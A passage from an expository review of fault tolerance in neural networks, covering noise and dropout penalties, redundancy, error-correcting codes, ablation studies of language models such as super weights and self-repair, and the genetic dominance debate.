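If the correct output is *t*, the squared error is (*t* − *y* − Σ *ε*ᵢ*c*ᵢ)². On average, every term containing a single *ε*ᵢ or a product of two different ones disappears, which leaves

(*t* − *y*)² + *σ*² Σ *c*ᵢ².

The first part is the ordinary error. The second part is a penalty, which is smallest when many units share the output equally. The penalty is *σ*² when one unit supplies an output of 1 and *σ*²/100 when 100 units share it equally. The trained weights in the last table give penalties of 0.52*σ*² for 0.6 and 0.4, 8.5*σ*² for 2.5 and −1.5, and 0.5*σ*² for two equal weights.

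Disabling units at random has almost the same effect. If each unit also drops out with probability *q*, the average squared error is

[*t* − (1 − *q*)*y*]² + (1 − *q*)(*q* + *σ*²) Σ *c*ᵢ².

When a network has both noisy and missing weights, the sum of squared contributions appears again, with a larger coefficient. Leung and Sum (2012), in *RBF Networks Under the Concurrent Fault Situation*, studied this combination in radial basis networks and derived a formula for predicting the faulty network's error.

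For networks with several layers, the penalty is only approximate because later units transform each disturbance non-linearly. Even so, Alan Murray and Peter Edwards reported in 1994 that weight noise during training improved both the performance and the fault tolerance of multilayer perceptrons. Kulakov and colleagues explain that faults during training distribute information more evenly over the weights.

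Segee and Carter found that training with randomly disabled units helped radial basis networks much more than multilayer perceptrons. The shape of the hidden units' responses probably explains much of the difference. A radial basis unit affects the output mainly near its own centre, where neighbouring units overlap with it and can supply part of the same output. A multilayer perceptron with S-shaped units can produce a similar local bump only by subtracting one curve from another. If the subtracted unit fails, the output stays high everywhere beyond the bump. To prevent this, training would need to duplicate both curves, which is harder than adjusting the weights of radial basis units that already overlap.

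In his dissertation, Segee reported that after such training, losing any single weight in a radial basis network either made no difference or improved performance. The formula above shows how a fault can improve a network. Suppose ten equal units should produce an output of 1, and each fails on one training trial in ten. The training error is smallest when the intact output is about 1.10, because the excess compensates for units that fail during training. Losing one unit then reduces the output from 1.10 to 0.99, which is closer to the correct value.

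Training for damage can make the intact network worse. Parra and Català (2001), in *Learning Fault Tolerance in Radial Basis Function Networks*, addressed this by choosing separate weights for the error with faults and the error without them to balance the two.

Wu and colleagues studied how many training examples a learner needs to find weights that perform nearly as well under faults as the best weights available to the network. If the faults are random and the learner knows their probabilities, the researchers' upper bound on the number of examples is the same as for ordinary learning, even when, for example, the signs of many weights flip at random.

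If an adversary chooses the worst fault for each input, the number can grow in proportion to the number of possible faults. But when the adversary can only delete connections, Wu and colleagues proved a limit that depends on the network's size, not on how many sets of connections the adversary can choose from. A network with 100 connections has about 10³⁰ such sets.

These results suggest that a shortage of examples isn't the main obstacle to training against random faults. However, they concern a learner that minimises the error under faults, which ordinary training doesn't do. They also don't show that the most tolerant weights would be tolerant enough to be useful, or that a learner could find them in a reasonable time.

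### The cost of complete protection

In 1995 Dhananjay Phatak and Israel Koren measured how many copies of the hidden units a network needs to tolerate every possible single fault. They proved that every network needs at least three and found that most need many more. Triplicating the whole network and taking a majority vote was usually the better option.

The reason lies in how an output unit adds up its inputs. Suppose it answers correctly as long as its total input is positive, and on some example the total is *m*. If a connection that should contribute +*W* sticks at −*W*, the total falls by 2*W*. With *k* copies of every hidden unit and a threshold scaled to match, the total rises to *km*, but one faulty connection still lowers it by only 2*W*. The answer remains correct if

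*km* > 2*W*.

If one connection originally supplied the whole total, *m* equals *W*, and three copies are enough. If larger positive and negative contributions cancel until *m* is only 0.2*W*, the network needs 11 copies. A connection that drops to zero lowers the total by only *W*, so two copies are enough in the first case and six in the second. Networks that rely on cancellation are therefore fragile and also need more copies to protect them.

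Partial protection required much less redundancy. Phatak and Koren found that their networks already tolerated many single faults and degraded gracefully without any extra copies, and that the first round of copying brought the largest improvement. This fits the arithmetic, since the first copy halves a connection's share of the total, while the second reduces it only from a half to a third. These results support the claim that networks can degrade gracefully, at least on average, without being trained for faults. They also show why the same networks could still fail a test that required every single fault to be harmless.

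### When a wide network is enough

Large networks tolerate faults better if width makes each unit less important. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) derived the expected error of a network whose neurons fail independently, each with a small probability *p*, and output 0 from then on.

They begin with two extreme cases. If the output is the average of *n* inputs that all equal 1, and each fails with probability *p*, the output falls by *p* on average, with a variance of about *p*/*n*. If the output depends on only one input, the variance is about *p*, however large *n* is. When *p* is 0.001, the standard deviation of the evenly shared output is about 0.003 for 100 inputs and 0.0003 for 10,000. With only one input that matters, it is about 0.03.

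El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that networks with several layers can follow the even case, so that the variance falls in proportion to 1/*n*. Their proof requires neurons to fail with a probability of at most about one in a thousand, and layers to have at least about 100 neurons. The network must also approach a continuous limit as it grows, in which neighbouring neurons compute similar functions and no neuron becomes disproportionately important. The activation functions must be smooth, which excludes the standard ReLU.

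The division of neurons among layers also matters, because a narrow layer makes the network more vulnerable to faults. If two layers are otherwise alike, the variance is proportional to 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂. For 100 neurons, this sum is 0.04 with 50 in each layer and 0.11 with 90 in one and 10 in the other.

Part of their theory does support the idea that robustness can be a by-product of learning the task, without training that rewards it directly. Once training has reached a minimum of the average error, a small change in the weights in any direction makes almost no difference to that error. Losing one neuron is a small change in a wide network whose neurons contribute equally. If *n* such neurons together produce the correct output of 1, losing one causes a squared error of 1/*n*², which is 0.01 for ten neurons and 0.0001 for 100. But if one neuron carries half the output, losing it causes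 a squared error of 0.25 however wide the network is.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested the theory mainly on networks that recognised handwritten digits. The variance fell with width as predicted, but they had trained these networks with penalties that favoured small, smoothly varying contributions from neighbouring neurons. The result confirms the mathematics but does not show that ordinary training meets its conditions.

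In another test, they trained networks of about 100 neurons with ten different dropout rates between 0 and 6 percent, then made neurons in the first layer fail with a probability of 5 percent. Higher dropout made the networks more robust. When used to order pairs of networks by dropout rate, the predicted variance got only 3.6 percent of pairs wrong. Predictions based on the overall size of the weights got about 25 to 32 percent wrong, so the way the load was shared evidently mattered more than the size of the weights.

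They also used the predicted variance as a training penalty. The penalty multiplies each neuron's activation by the effect of a small change in that activation on the error, squares the result, and sums over all neurons. This extends the sum from the noise calculation to deeper networks. Networks trained with the penalty were about as resilient as those trained with dropout.

Their evidence is weaker for networks trained without such help. They compared three existing image classifiers, VGG16, VGG19 and MobileNet, and found that the wider ones tolerated failures better, but they used only one image, and the architectures differed in more than width.

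A guarantee for any particular network still required running several copies of it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues designed a procedure that trains a network with their penalty, then takes the median of the copies' outputs so that a few badly wrong copies can't affect the result. In one test on digits, a network with 500 neurons in its first layer needed 20 copies to keep the probability of an additional loss above 0.009 down to one in 100,000.

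### Codes that correct errors

All these methods limit the damage from faults, but errors can still accumulate over a long computation. In 1956 John von Neumann showed that a circuit can prevent this by keeping several copies of each signal and repeatedly taking a majority vote among them to correct errors. This works even if the components that take the vote are unreliable, provided they don't fail too often.

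Suppose a circuit carries many copies of one bit. In each round, it replaces every copy with the majority of three randomly chosen ones, using a voting component that gives the wrong answer with probability *p*. If a fraction *e* of the copies is wrong before the vote, the fraction afterwards is

*p* + (1 − 2*p*)(3*e*² − 2*e*³).

Starting from copies that are all correct, the fraction of wrong copies eventually approaches these values:

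| Chance that a voting component fails | Wrong copies after many rounds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 16% | 38% |
| 17% | 50% |

The threshold is one in six. Below it, most copies stay correct indefinitely, and adding copies can make a wrong majority arbitrarily unlikely. Above it, the copies eventually lose all information about the original bit. A short computation would show only a gradual decline as components became less reliable, because the information takes many rounds to disappear near the threshold.

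In *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (2022), Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues extended this idea to neural networks. They considered two faults: connections that randomly drop out, and continuous noise in each neuron's output. Voting can handle the dropped connections, but it can't remove continuous noise. To correct the noise, they borrowed a code from grid cells, neurons that record an animal's position at several repeating scales.

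The principle resembles identifying a number from 0 to 14 by its remainders after division by 3, 5, 7 and 11. The number 8, for example, gives 2, 3, 1 and 8. Any two numbers in this range share at most one of the four remainders. If a fault changes one of the remainders for 8, the number 8 still matches the other three, while every other number matches at most two. A grid code represents positions in a similar way. Its valid combinations of signals are far enough apart that a network can usually move a slightly distorted combination back to the right one.

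Zlokapa and colleagues proved that a network of faulty neurons can compute any logical formula with any desired reliability if both kinds of fault stay below certain thresholds. For a formula with *N* logical operations and a permitted error probability of *ε*, the number of neurons grows as *N* multiplied by a power of log(*N*/*ε*), so it rises slowly as *ε* shrinks. They estimate that the fault rates of biological neurons are below the thresholds. Neurons like those in the brain could therefore in principle compute reliably in this way, but the result doesn't show that the cortex does so.

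This construction is robust by design, without any training. Its robustness is therefore intrinsic to the code, but the code needs additional neurons that keep correcting errors, and reliability collapses above the threshold. None of the ordinarily trained networks in the fault-injection experiments were given an error-correcting mechanism like this.

A newer question is whether networks can acquire error-correcting codes without a designer. *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, a 2026 paper whose authors include Ila Fiete and Isaac Chuang from the earlier project, proposes that such codes can evolve in systems exposed to noise. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) cites that work and addresses fault tolerance in the large models on which many AI systems are built. If noise leads systems to develop these codes, the systems' robustness would be more like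 the result of training with faults than a by-product of the task.

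## Removing parts of deep networks and language models

Language models are a demanding test of the idea that each part of a network matters less as the network gets wider. They can have hundreds of billions of weights, whereas the fault injection researchers worked with networks small enough to damage one part at a time. Developers usually have no reason to make language models work with parts missing, so any tolerance the models show probably comes from something other than deliberate design.

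Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes this list, called the residual stream, as input and adds its output to it. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

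Researchers often measure damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

### Random and targeted losses

Losing a few random parts usually does a language model little harm. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) silenced up to 1,000 random neurons in each of three models with about 70 billion parameters, and perplexity rose gradually. By their count, a model of this size has around a billion neurons, so they silenced at most about one in a million.

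Two other projects compared removing random parts with removing parts that the researchers had selected as important. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for attention heads. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) did it for models in which each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

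| Model | Parts removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 random attention heads | Mathematics score down 6%, general knowledge down 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The 5 heads most important for mathematics | Mathematics score down 41%, general tasks down 1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random experts | Average accuracy 70.2% before, 70.4% after |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 selected experts out of 6,144 | Average accuracy 70.2% before, 55.0% after |
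| DeepSeek-R1 | Random experts | Average accuracy 75.6% before, 75.5% after |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 selected experts out of 15,677 | Average accuracy 75.6% before, 1.8% after |

The random removals fit Rumelhart and McClelland's description well, but the targeted ones do not. Removing the five mathematics heads also caused a selective loss, severely damaging one skill while leaving general performance almost unchanged.

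An ability can be spread across many attention heads yet depend little on the rest of the model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction, in which a model uses an earlier occurrence of a sequence to predict how a repeat will continue. In GPT-2-large, removing the five heads that showed this behaviour most strongly destroyed only 3.6 percent of the ability, though in four other models the five strongest heads mattered on their own. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads destroyed 97.1 percent of the ability, while removing 443 heads from outside the group destroyed only 2.9 percent.

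*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tests the removal of every component of one type. It reports that Qwen3.5-0.8B, which uses two kinds of attention, fell from 49 to 25 percent on four-choice exam questions, no better than guessing, when it lost all 18 layers of one kind. This result doesn't contradict the PDP claim, which concerns scattered losses within a module.

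### Skipping whole layers

A transformer can often lose an entire layer because its layers add to a shared stream. If the stream starts as *z*₀ and layer *l* contributes *c*ₗ, the stream after *L* layers is

*z*₀ + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*_*L*.

In a network with skip connections, removing a layer deletes one term from a sum and changes the later terms only indirectly. Without skip connections, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so removing one cuts the only path from input to output.

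In 2016, Veit and colleagues found that image networks with skip connections tolerated the loss of layers, even when trained without stochastic depth, a method that drops layers at random during training. Networks without skip connections did not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes this result and repeats the experiment on a transformer. Only the first layer proved crucial, and removing any other single layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. Much of this tolerance therefore comes from the architecture, regardless of how the layers encode information.

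Later experiments found larger losses. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted or swapped neighbouring layers and found that models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy. Models with more layers were more robust. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) found that the middle layers, unlike the first and last, were surprisingly uniform. They also found that for some kinds of problem a model could skip layers or run them in a different order.

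*No Free Swap* (2026) reports that removing any one of three layers from the 24-layer GPT-2-Medium raised perplexity by 5.1 to 6.5 percent, and removing two layers raised it by 11.8 percent. It says the damage grows faster than the number of layers removed. But if each removal multiplied perplexity by its own factor, removing any two of those three layers would raise it by 10.8 to 12.3 percent. The measured increase falls within that range, so it is weak evidence that removing one layer makes removing a second more harmful.

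How well a language model tolerates the removal of layers also depends on the task. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing certain single layers sharply reduced scores on mathematical word problems and programming, while summarisation scores stayed largely stable. The sensitive layers differed between model families. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics questions depended on layers across more of the network than common-sense questions did.

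One likely reason is that an error at any step of a long solution can spoil the result. If damage lowers the reliability of each step from 99.9 to 99 percent, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error falls from 90 to 37 percent. The same damage may hardly affect the score of a summary, because one poor word leaves the rest of the summary usable.

### Networks that memorise and networks that generalise

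What a network has learned can affect its tolerance of damage as much as its design does. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They trained image classifiers on data with some or all of the labels shuffled. No rule connects an image to a random label, so a network can get these examples right only by memorising them. They then removed units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images, which had been almost perfect before the damage.

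Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy sooner, as parts were removed, than networks that had learned true labels. This held for a small network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer network on small photographs and a 50-layer network on the large ImageNet collection.

The comparison matters because the PDP claim is supposed to apply to distributed networks in general. Within each comparison, the networks had the same architecture and size, so neither can explain why some were more fragile. The memorising networks were also more sensitive to noise added to every unit at once, so dependence on a few special units is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, which makes any random disturbance more likely to disrupt something important. A heavily loaded Hopfield network is fragile for a similar reason.

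The difference also appeared among networks trained on true labels. Of 200 such networks with the same architecture, the five that generalised best to new images withstood damage better than the five that generalised worst. Learning the regularities in a task may therefore produce some robustness as a by-product.

Units that responded mainly to one class of image were not especially important. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with how much harm removing it caused, and in the network for small photographs the correlation was negative (−0.43). A unit can therefore look like part of a local code but contribute little to the network's performance.

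Training methods also affected robustness. Digit networks trained with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent all tolerated losing roughly the same share of units as had been dropped in training. Beyond that share, the memorising networks deteriorated much faster. Morcos and colleagues explain that a memorising network can withstand dropout by making just enough copies of its information. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity during training, also made networks consistently more robust, although it is usually used to help them learn.

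### Self-repair without dropout

Later layers in a transformer sometimes compensate for a removed layer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts to complete, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts, then measured the score of the token the intact model had favoured.

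They compared two quantities. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the favoured token's score. Its total effect is how far the score falls when the layer is missing and all the later layers respond to its absence. One might expect the total effect to be larger, since later layers have lost an input that they normally use. In most layers it was smaller, for two reasons:

- Another attention layer often contributed more than usual. In one example, removing the attention heads in layer 18 increased the contribution from those in layer 20.
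- Late MLP layers normally lower the favoured token's score. When the push from attention was missing, they lowered it less.

Suppose the removed layer normally adds 10 points, a later attention layer adds 2, and a late MLP subtracts 4, for a total of 8. After the removal, the attention layer might add 5 and the MLP might subtract nothing, so the total falls to 5, a loss of 3 points instead of 10. These invented figures match the 70 percent recovery that McGrath and colleagues found in the middle layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect compensation for single attention heads in several families of models.

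Other researchers had already found backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suggested that dropout caused them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without any form of dropout, including methods that skip whole layers. So dropout is not necessary for self-repair, though it might still strengthen it in models that use dropout.

The MLP response in particular may have nothing to do with damage, because a layer that reduces an excessive score will reduce it less when the score is already low. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related kind of negative feedback in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, so if the two are equally large, the second cancels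 about a fifth of the first.

The correction grew roughly in proportion to the contribution it corrected, so removing a layer should also remove most of the correction that follows it. In one model, Patrawala and colleagues saw no consistent sign of this pattern after 5 percent of training, but it had begun to appear by 21 percent, so the model evidently learned it. The GPT-2 and Phi families didn't show the pattern, and the researchers tentatively attribute its absence to the dropout in those models' designs. If they are right, dropout can't be the source of the pattern, but these families may differ from the others in other ways too.

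Transformers also have a normalisation step that rescales the residual stream before the final readout. If damage weakens every contribution equally, rescaling restores their original strength, which avoids the fixed-threshold problem of the averaging codes, but it can't restore information that only the missing part carried.

### The pressures that remain

Even without dropout, other pressures in training, such as gradient noise, could lead a network to spread its computation across many parts. Training usually estimates each change to the weights from a small random batch of examples, so the weights keep moving slightly even when the average error has almost stopped falling. If tiny changes in the weights greatly increase the error, this movement tends to push the network towards less sensitive settings. The effect resembles that of training with weight noise, which favours many small contributions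 over a few large ones, but gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others.

Another is weight decay, which evened out the load in the example with two hidden units. The penalty favoured networks that could survive damage, although training did not reward this directly. Developers normally use weight decay for other reasons, so whether the resulting robustness is a by-product of the task is partly a matter of definition.

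McGrath and colleagues propose a third possibility, "natural dropout", but stress that it is a conjecture. Updates during training may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks with backups. Their experiment rules out one explanation for self-repair but can't show that self-repair would persist without these other pressures.

### Weights and neurons that a model cannot lose

Despite this tolerance, some language models depend on a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in Llama-7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70 to 35 percent, roughly what guessing would give, and its perplexity on encyclopedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other large weights, some of them larger than that one, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of the models they examined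 had one to three of these "super weights", and none had more than six.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, removed weights that Yu and colleagues had identified in five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all of them. In five other models, they removed weights chosen only for their size and found no measurable effect. They conclude that this sensitivity isn't universal. But choosing by size is a poor test, because the Llama-7B experiment had already shown that most very large weights are not critical. Qin and colleagues found critical neurons in one of the five apparently unaffected models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

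In all 21 models they tested, Qin and colleagues found a set of 3 to 45 neurons whose joint loss raised perplexity at least tenfold. The severity varied enormously. Losing three neurons made Gemma-7B's perplexity astronomically high, whereas losing 45 raised that of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 7.4 to 101. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they tested every combination of the four critical neurons:

| Critical neurons silenced | Perplexity |
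|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | About 1.6 million |

This looks more like a local code with four copies than a distributed code. The model works as long as any one of the four neurons does, so tests of single faults would miss the collapse that occurs when all four fail.

These parts seem critical because much of the model relies on the same signal. Yu and colleagues found that the super weight helps create an extremely large activation that persists in the residual stream through all later layers. Restoring this activation after removing the weight raised average accuracy from 35 to about 50 percent, so losing it accounts for only part of the damage. Su and colleagues traced similar activations to the critical experts in their models. Removing those experts disrupted "attention sinks", which are tokens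 that receive much of the attention from many heads. A model can therefore spread its knowledge widely and still depend on one small part for a signal that every layer needs.

Random tests can miss critical parts because they are so few. If an experimenter removes three of Qwen3-30B-A3B's 6,144 experts at random, the chance of hitting any of the three critical experts is about 0.15 percent. The chance is far smaller for a set of neurons whose loss does harm only when all of them fail. If three neurons in a billion form such a set, removing a random tenth of the neurons would remove the whole set only once in a thousand trials.

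Averages can also make sudden failures look gradual. If many copies of Llama-7B each lost a random share of their weights, and only the super weight mattered, removing 10 percent of the weights would make a tenth of the copies collapse and leave average accuracy at 67 percent. Removing 30 percent would leave it at 60 percent. The average would decline smoothly even though each copy was either unharmed or collapsed.

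### Losses that an average hides

The same problem arises when damage lowers accuracy on only a few kinds of input. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) examines pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller, and quantisation, which stores weights less precisely. Compressed image classifiers had nearly the same overall accuracy as the originals, but their answers differed sharply on a small subset of images. If 2 percent of images are of a rare kind and accuracy on them drops from 80 to 30 percent, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

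Pruning can leave a network's average performance almost unchanged while ruining its performance on particular cases, even though engineers choose which weights to remove so as to limit the loss. The word-reading networks similarly lost rare exceptions before regular words. Because the weights are chosen, pruning is not quite a test of random damage.

*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) explains why some groups of examples suffer more. If pruning changes the weights by a small amount *δ*, the error on group *g* changes by roughly

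*G*_*g*·*δ* + ½*δ*ᵀ*H*_*g**δ*.

The gradient *G*_*g* measures how steeply that group's error changes with the weights, and the Hessian *H*_*g* measures how sharply that slope changes. Groups whose error has a larger gradient or sharper curvature are at greater risk.

Training can protect average performance without protecting every group. Suppose 95 percent of examples belong to one group and 5 percent to another. At a minimum of the average error, the slopes of the two groups' errors, weighted by group size, must cancel. A small change in the network's weights might therefore raise the small group's error by 19 times as much as it lowers the large group's, while the average stays almost the same. The opposite change would help the small group, but if its error is also more sharply curved, a large enough change in either direction will hurt it.

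The argument that wide networks become robust at a minimum of the average error therefore gives reason to expect robust average performance, but not robust performance on every kind of input. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* also describes a retraining method that largely removed the differences between groups, so losing weights doesn't have to harm some groups more than others.

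Different measures can show very different amounts of damage to the same model. Su and colleagues report that removing DeepSeek-R1's ten critical experts raised perplexity only from 3.3 to 5.2 but reduced its scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems from 79 and 66 percent to zero. In OLMo-7B, perplexity showed the greater damage. Subramanian and colleagues found that removing the model's super weights raised perplexity more than 4,000-fold but lowered accuracy on easy science questions only from 73 to 60 percent. Those questions offered fixed answers, so the model only had to score the right one above the others, which it could do even when it could no longer predict text.

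### A controlled test of training pressure

To find out how much tolerance comes from training pressure, an experimenter would need to train pairs of networks that have the same architecture, size, starting weights and training data but differ in one pressure. One pair would differ in dropout, another in weight decay and a third in gradient noise, which the experimenter could nearly eliminate by calculating every update from all the training data. A final network would train without any of the three. Using all the data for each update would take a great deal of computation for a large language model, so the first tests would have to use small ones.

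The networks should also be equally accurate on new data before they are damaged. Otherwise, a method that improved generalisation might appear to protect against damage directly, since networks that generalise better tend to be more robust. Comparing the networks when they reach the same accuracy during training would reduce this problem.

The experimenter would then remove the same random sets of units, heads and layers from every network, and record how well the network handled each kind of input after each removal. The experimenter would also need to search separately for critical parts, because random removals would almost certainly miss them. Repeating the experiment with different starting weights would show whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. Testing versions without skip connections or normalisation would help separate the effects of architecture from those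 of training.

Researchers have run parts of this test. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) trained the same large translation model with and without dropping whole attention heads during training, then removed various shares of the heads. The model trained with dropped heads kept more of its translation quality. Morcos and colleagues compared networks with and without batch normalisation, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared ten dropout rates, including zero. These experiments show that training pressure can increase tolerance, but they can't show how much tolerance would remain without that pressure, because none of them removed dropout, weight decay and gradient noise all at once.

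## The intrinsic-robustness hypothesis for gene networks

Random mutations alter genes in every generation, but many leave an organism's traits unchanged. This mutational robustness may have evolved because it protects organisms from harmful mutations, or it may be a side effect of something else. In *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness*, de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues (2003) sorted its possible origins into three hypotheses: adaptive, congruent and intrinsic.

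### The dispute over dominance

All three hypotheses go back to an argument about dominance among the founders of population genetics. Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene. If one copy is defective and the organism still looks normal, the working version is dominant. Dominance is therefore a simple case of mutational robustness.

In 1928 Ronald Fisher proposed the adaptive hypothesis, which holds that selection favoured dominance directly, by spreading other genes that hide the effects of defective copies. Almost any mutation makes a well-adapted trait worse, so a gene that weakens the effects of mutations should have an advantage.

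Selection favors protection against mutations only weakly, because the advantage is tiny. Suppose harmful mutations in a gene arise at a rate *U* per generation, and each lowers its carrier's fitness by *s*. Selection removes the carriers until their frequency is about *U*/*s*, so the average loss of fitness in the population is *s* × *U*/*s*, or *U*. Even perfect protection can therefore raise fitness by no more than *U*, however harmful the mutations are. For a gene that mutates once in 100,000 copies, that is 0.001 percent. Random changes in gene frequency outweigh so small an advantage unless the population is larger than about 1/*U*, or 100,000.

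de Visser and colleagues point out that this objection loses force when one mechanism protects many genes. Protection for 1,000 such genes would bring an advantage of about 1 percent, which selection could act on in a population of a few hundred.

J. B. S. Haldane suggested in 1930 that dominance came from safety margins. In his account, organisms evolve to make more of an enzyme than they normally need so that they don't run short under unusual conditions, and the surplus also compensates for a defective copy of the gene. This is the congruent hypothesis, in which robustness to mutation is a side effect of robustness to the environment. One argument for it is that the environment disturbs traits far more than mutation does. According to estimates cited by de Visser and colleagues, one generation of new mutations adds only 0.1 to 1 percent as much variation to a trait as the environment does.

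Heat-shock proteins, which help other proteins fold, are a candidate example. When researchers disrupted one of them, Hsp90, in fruit flies and the plant *Arabidopsis*, hidden genetic differences began to affect the organisms' traits. But these proteins also do other vital work, so their buffering effect doesn't reveal why they evolved. *A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form* (2021) similarly cautions that a gene variant can disrupt canalization, the biologist Conrad Waddington's term for the buffering of development, without being a broken version of something that evolved to stabilise development.

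The intrinsic hypothesis, which Sewall Wright argued for in 1929, explains dominance as a by-product of selection for a faster flow of material through chains of enzymes. In his account, the chemistry of those chains then made the loss of one gene copy almost harmless, so dominance needed no protective mechanism.

De Visser and colleagues say that intrinsic robustness is a by-product of adapting the trait. It therefore requires directional selection, which pushes a trait towards a better value, but not selection for robustness. In a neural network, the equivalent is robustness that comes from learning the task rather than from the form of the code. The adaptive hypothesis corresponds to training with dropout or injected faults. The congruent hypothesis corresponds to training with noisy inputs, if that also happens to protect against lost units.

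de Visser and colleagues compare the three using an imaginary landscape in which each point is one setting of a gene network's parameters and all the working settings form a high plateau. Mutations move a population's members about at random. If the whole plateau is wide, most working networks can absorb mutations, and robustness is intrinsic. If much of it is narrow, evolution will probably reach a narrow part first, and robustness improves only if selection then moves the population towards a wider part. Environmental disturbances shrink the plateau, so networks that survive them tend to lie well inside it, where mutations are less dangerous too.

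### Ten enzymes in a row

In 1981, Henrik Kacser and James Burns went further than Wright, arguing that dominance follows inevitably from the biochemistry of pathways with many enzymes and so needs no evolutionary explanation.

The simplest version of the argument is a chain of *n* reactions, in which each enzyme converts the previous enzyme's product. Suppose each reaction runs at a rate proportional to its enzyme's activity *e*ᵢ and to the drop in concentration across that step, with concentrations scaled to allow for reversible reactions. In a steady state, material passes through every step at the same rate *J*, so the drop across step *i* must be *J*/*e*ᵢ. Adding up the drops gives the total difference *D* between the two ends of the chain, and therefore

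*J* = *D* / Σ(1/*e*ᵢ).

The steps behave like electrical resistances in series. Ten enzymes of activity 1 give a total resistance of 10. Halving one enzyme's activity raises that step's resistance from 1 to 2 and the total to 11, so the flux falls to 10/11 of its original value, a loss of about 9 percent. Material builds up before the weakened step and becomes scarcer after it, which nearly doubles the concentration difference that drives the reaction and compensates for most of the lost activity.

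The same formula shows why Wright's version involves selection. Suppose the other nine enzymes have an activity of 1 and selection for higher flux gradually raises the activity of the tenth.

| Activity of the tenth enzyme | Flux, as a share of the highest possible | Flux lost if the activity halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 34% |
| 1 | 90% | 9% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

Selection for flux alone moves the enzyme to a range where halving its activity hardly matters. Nothing in this process rewards tolerance of mutations.

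*Robustness and evolution* (Félix and Wagner, 2006) describes a similar plateau in the development of the vulva in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. A signal from a neighbouring cell starts the process, and the vulva normally forms from three of the six cells able to produce it. Worms with only one working copy of the signal's gene still develop normally. This and other evidence suggests that the same three cells respond over a range of signal strengths.

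Athel Cornish-Bowden in 1987, Michael Savageau in 1992 and several others objected to Kacser and Burns's claim that dominance is inevitable. The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If one step accounts for half the total resistance, halving its enzyme lowers the flux by 33 percent, and if it accounts for 90 percent, by 47 percent. The formula also assumes that an enzyme works faster when more substrate is available. An enzyme already working at full capacity can't speed up, so if it limits the pathway's flux, losing half of it halves the flux. Even a 9 percent loss can matter if an organism needs nearly all of the flux. Dominance is thus a likely result of long pathways under certain conditions, and those conditions can evolve. Wright also thought that evolution could modify dominance.

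The enzyme chain is a poor model of distributed coding because every step is essential. If both copies of any gene fail completely, no other enzyme takes over the missing one's work, and the flux falls to zero. The chain tolerates a weakened enzyme because its output has levelled off, much as Piuri's S-shaped units masked small faults in their inputs. Networks in which many genes jointly control each gene are a closer parallel.

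### Wagner's gene network

The biologist Andreas Wagner published a model of such a network in 1996. Each gene *i* has an activity *s*ᵢ, which is +1 if the gene is on and −1 if it is off. A weight *w*ᵢⱼ gives the effect of gene *j*'s product on gene *i*. Positive weights activate, negative weights repress, and a weight of zero means no effect. At each step, every gene adds up its inputs:

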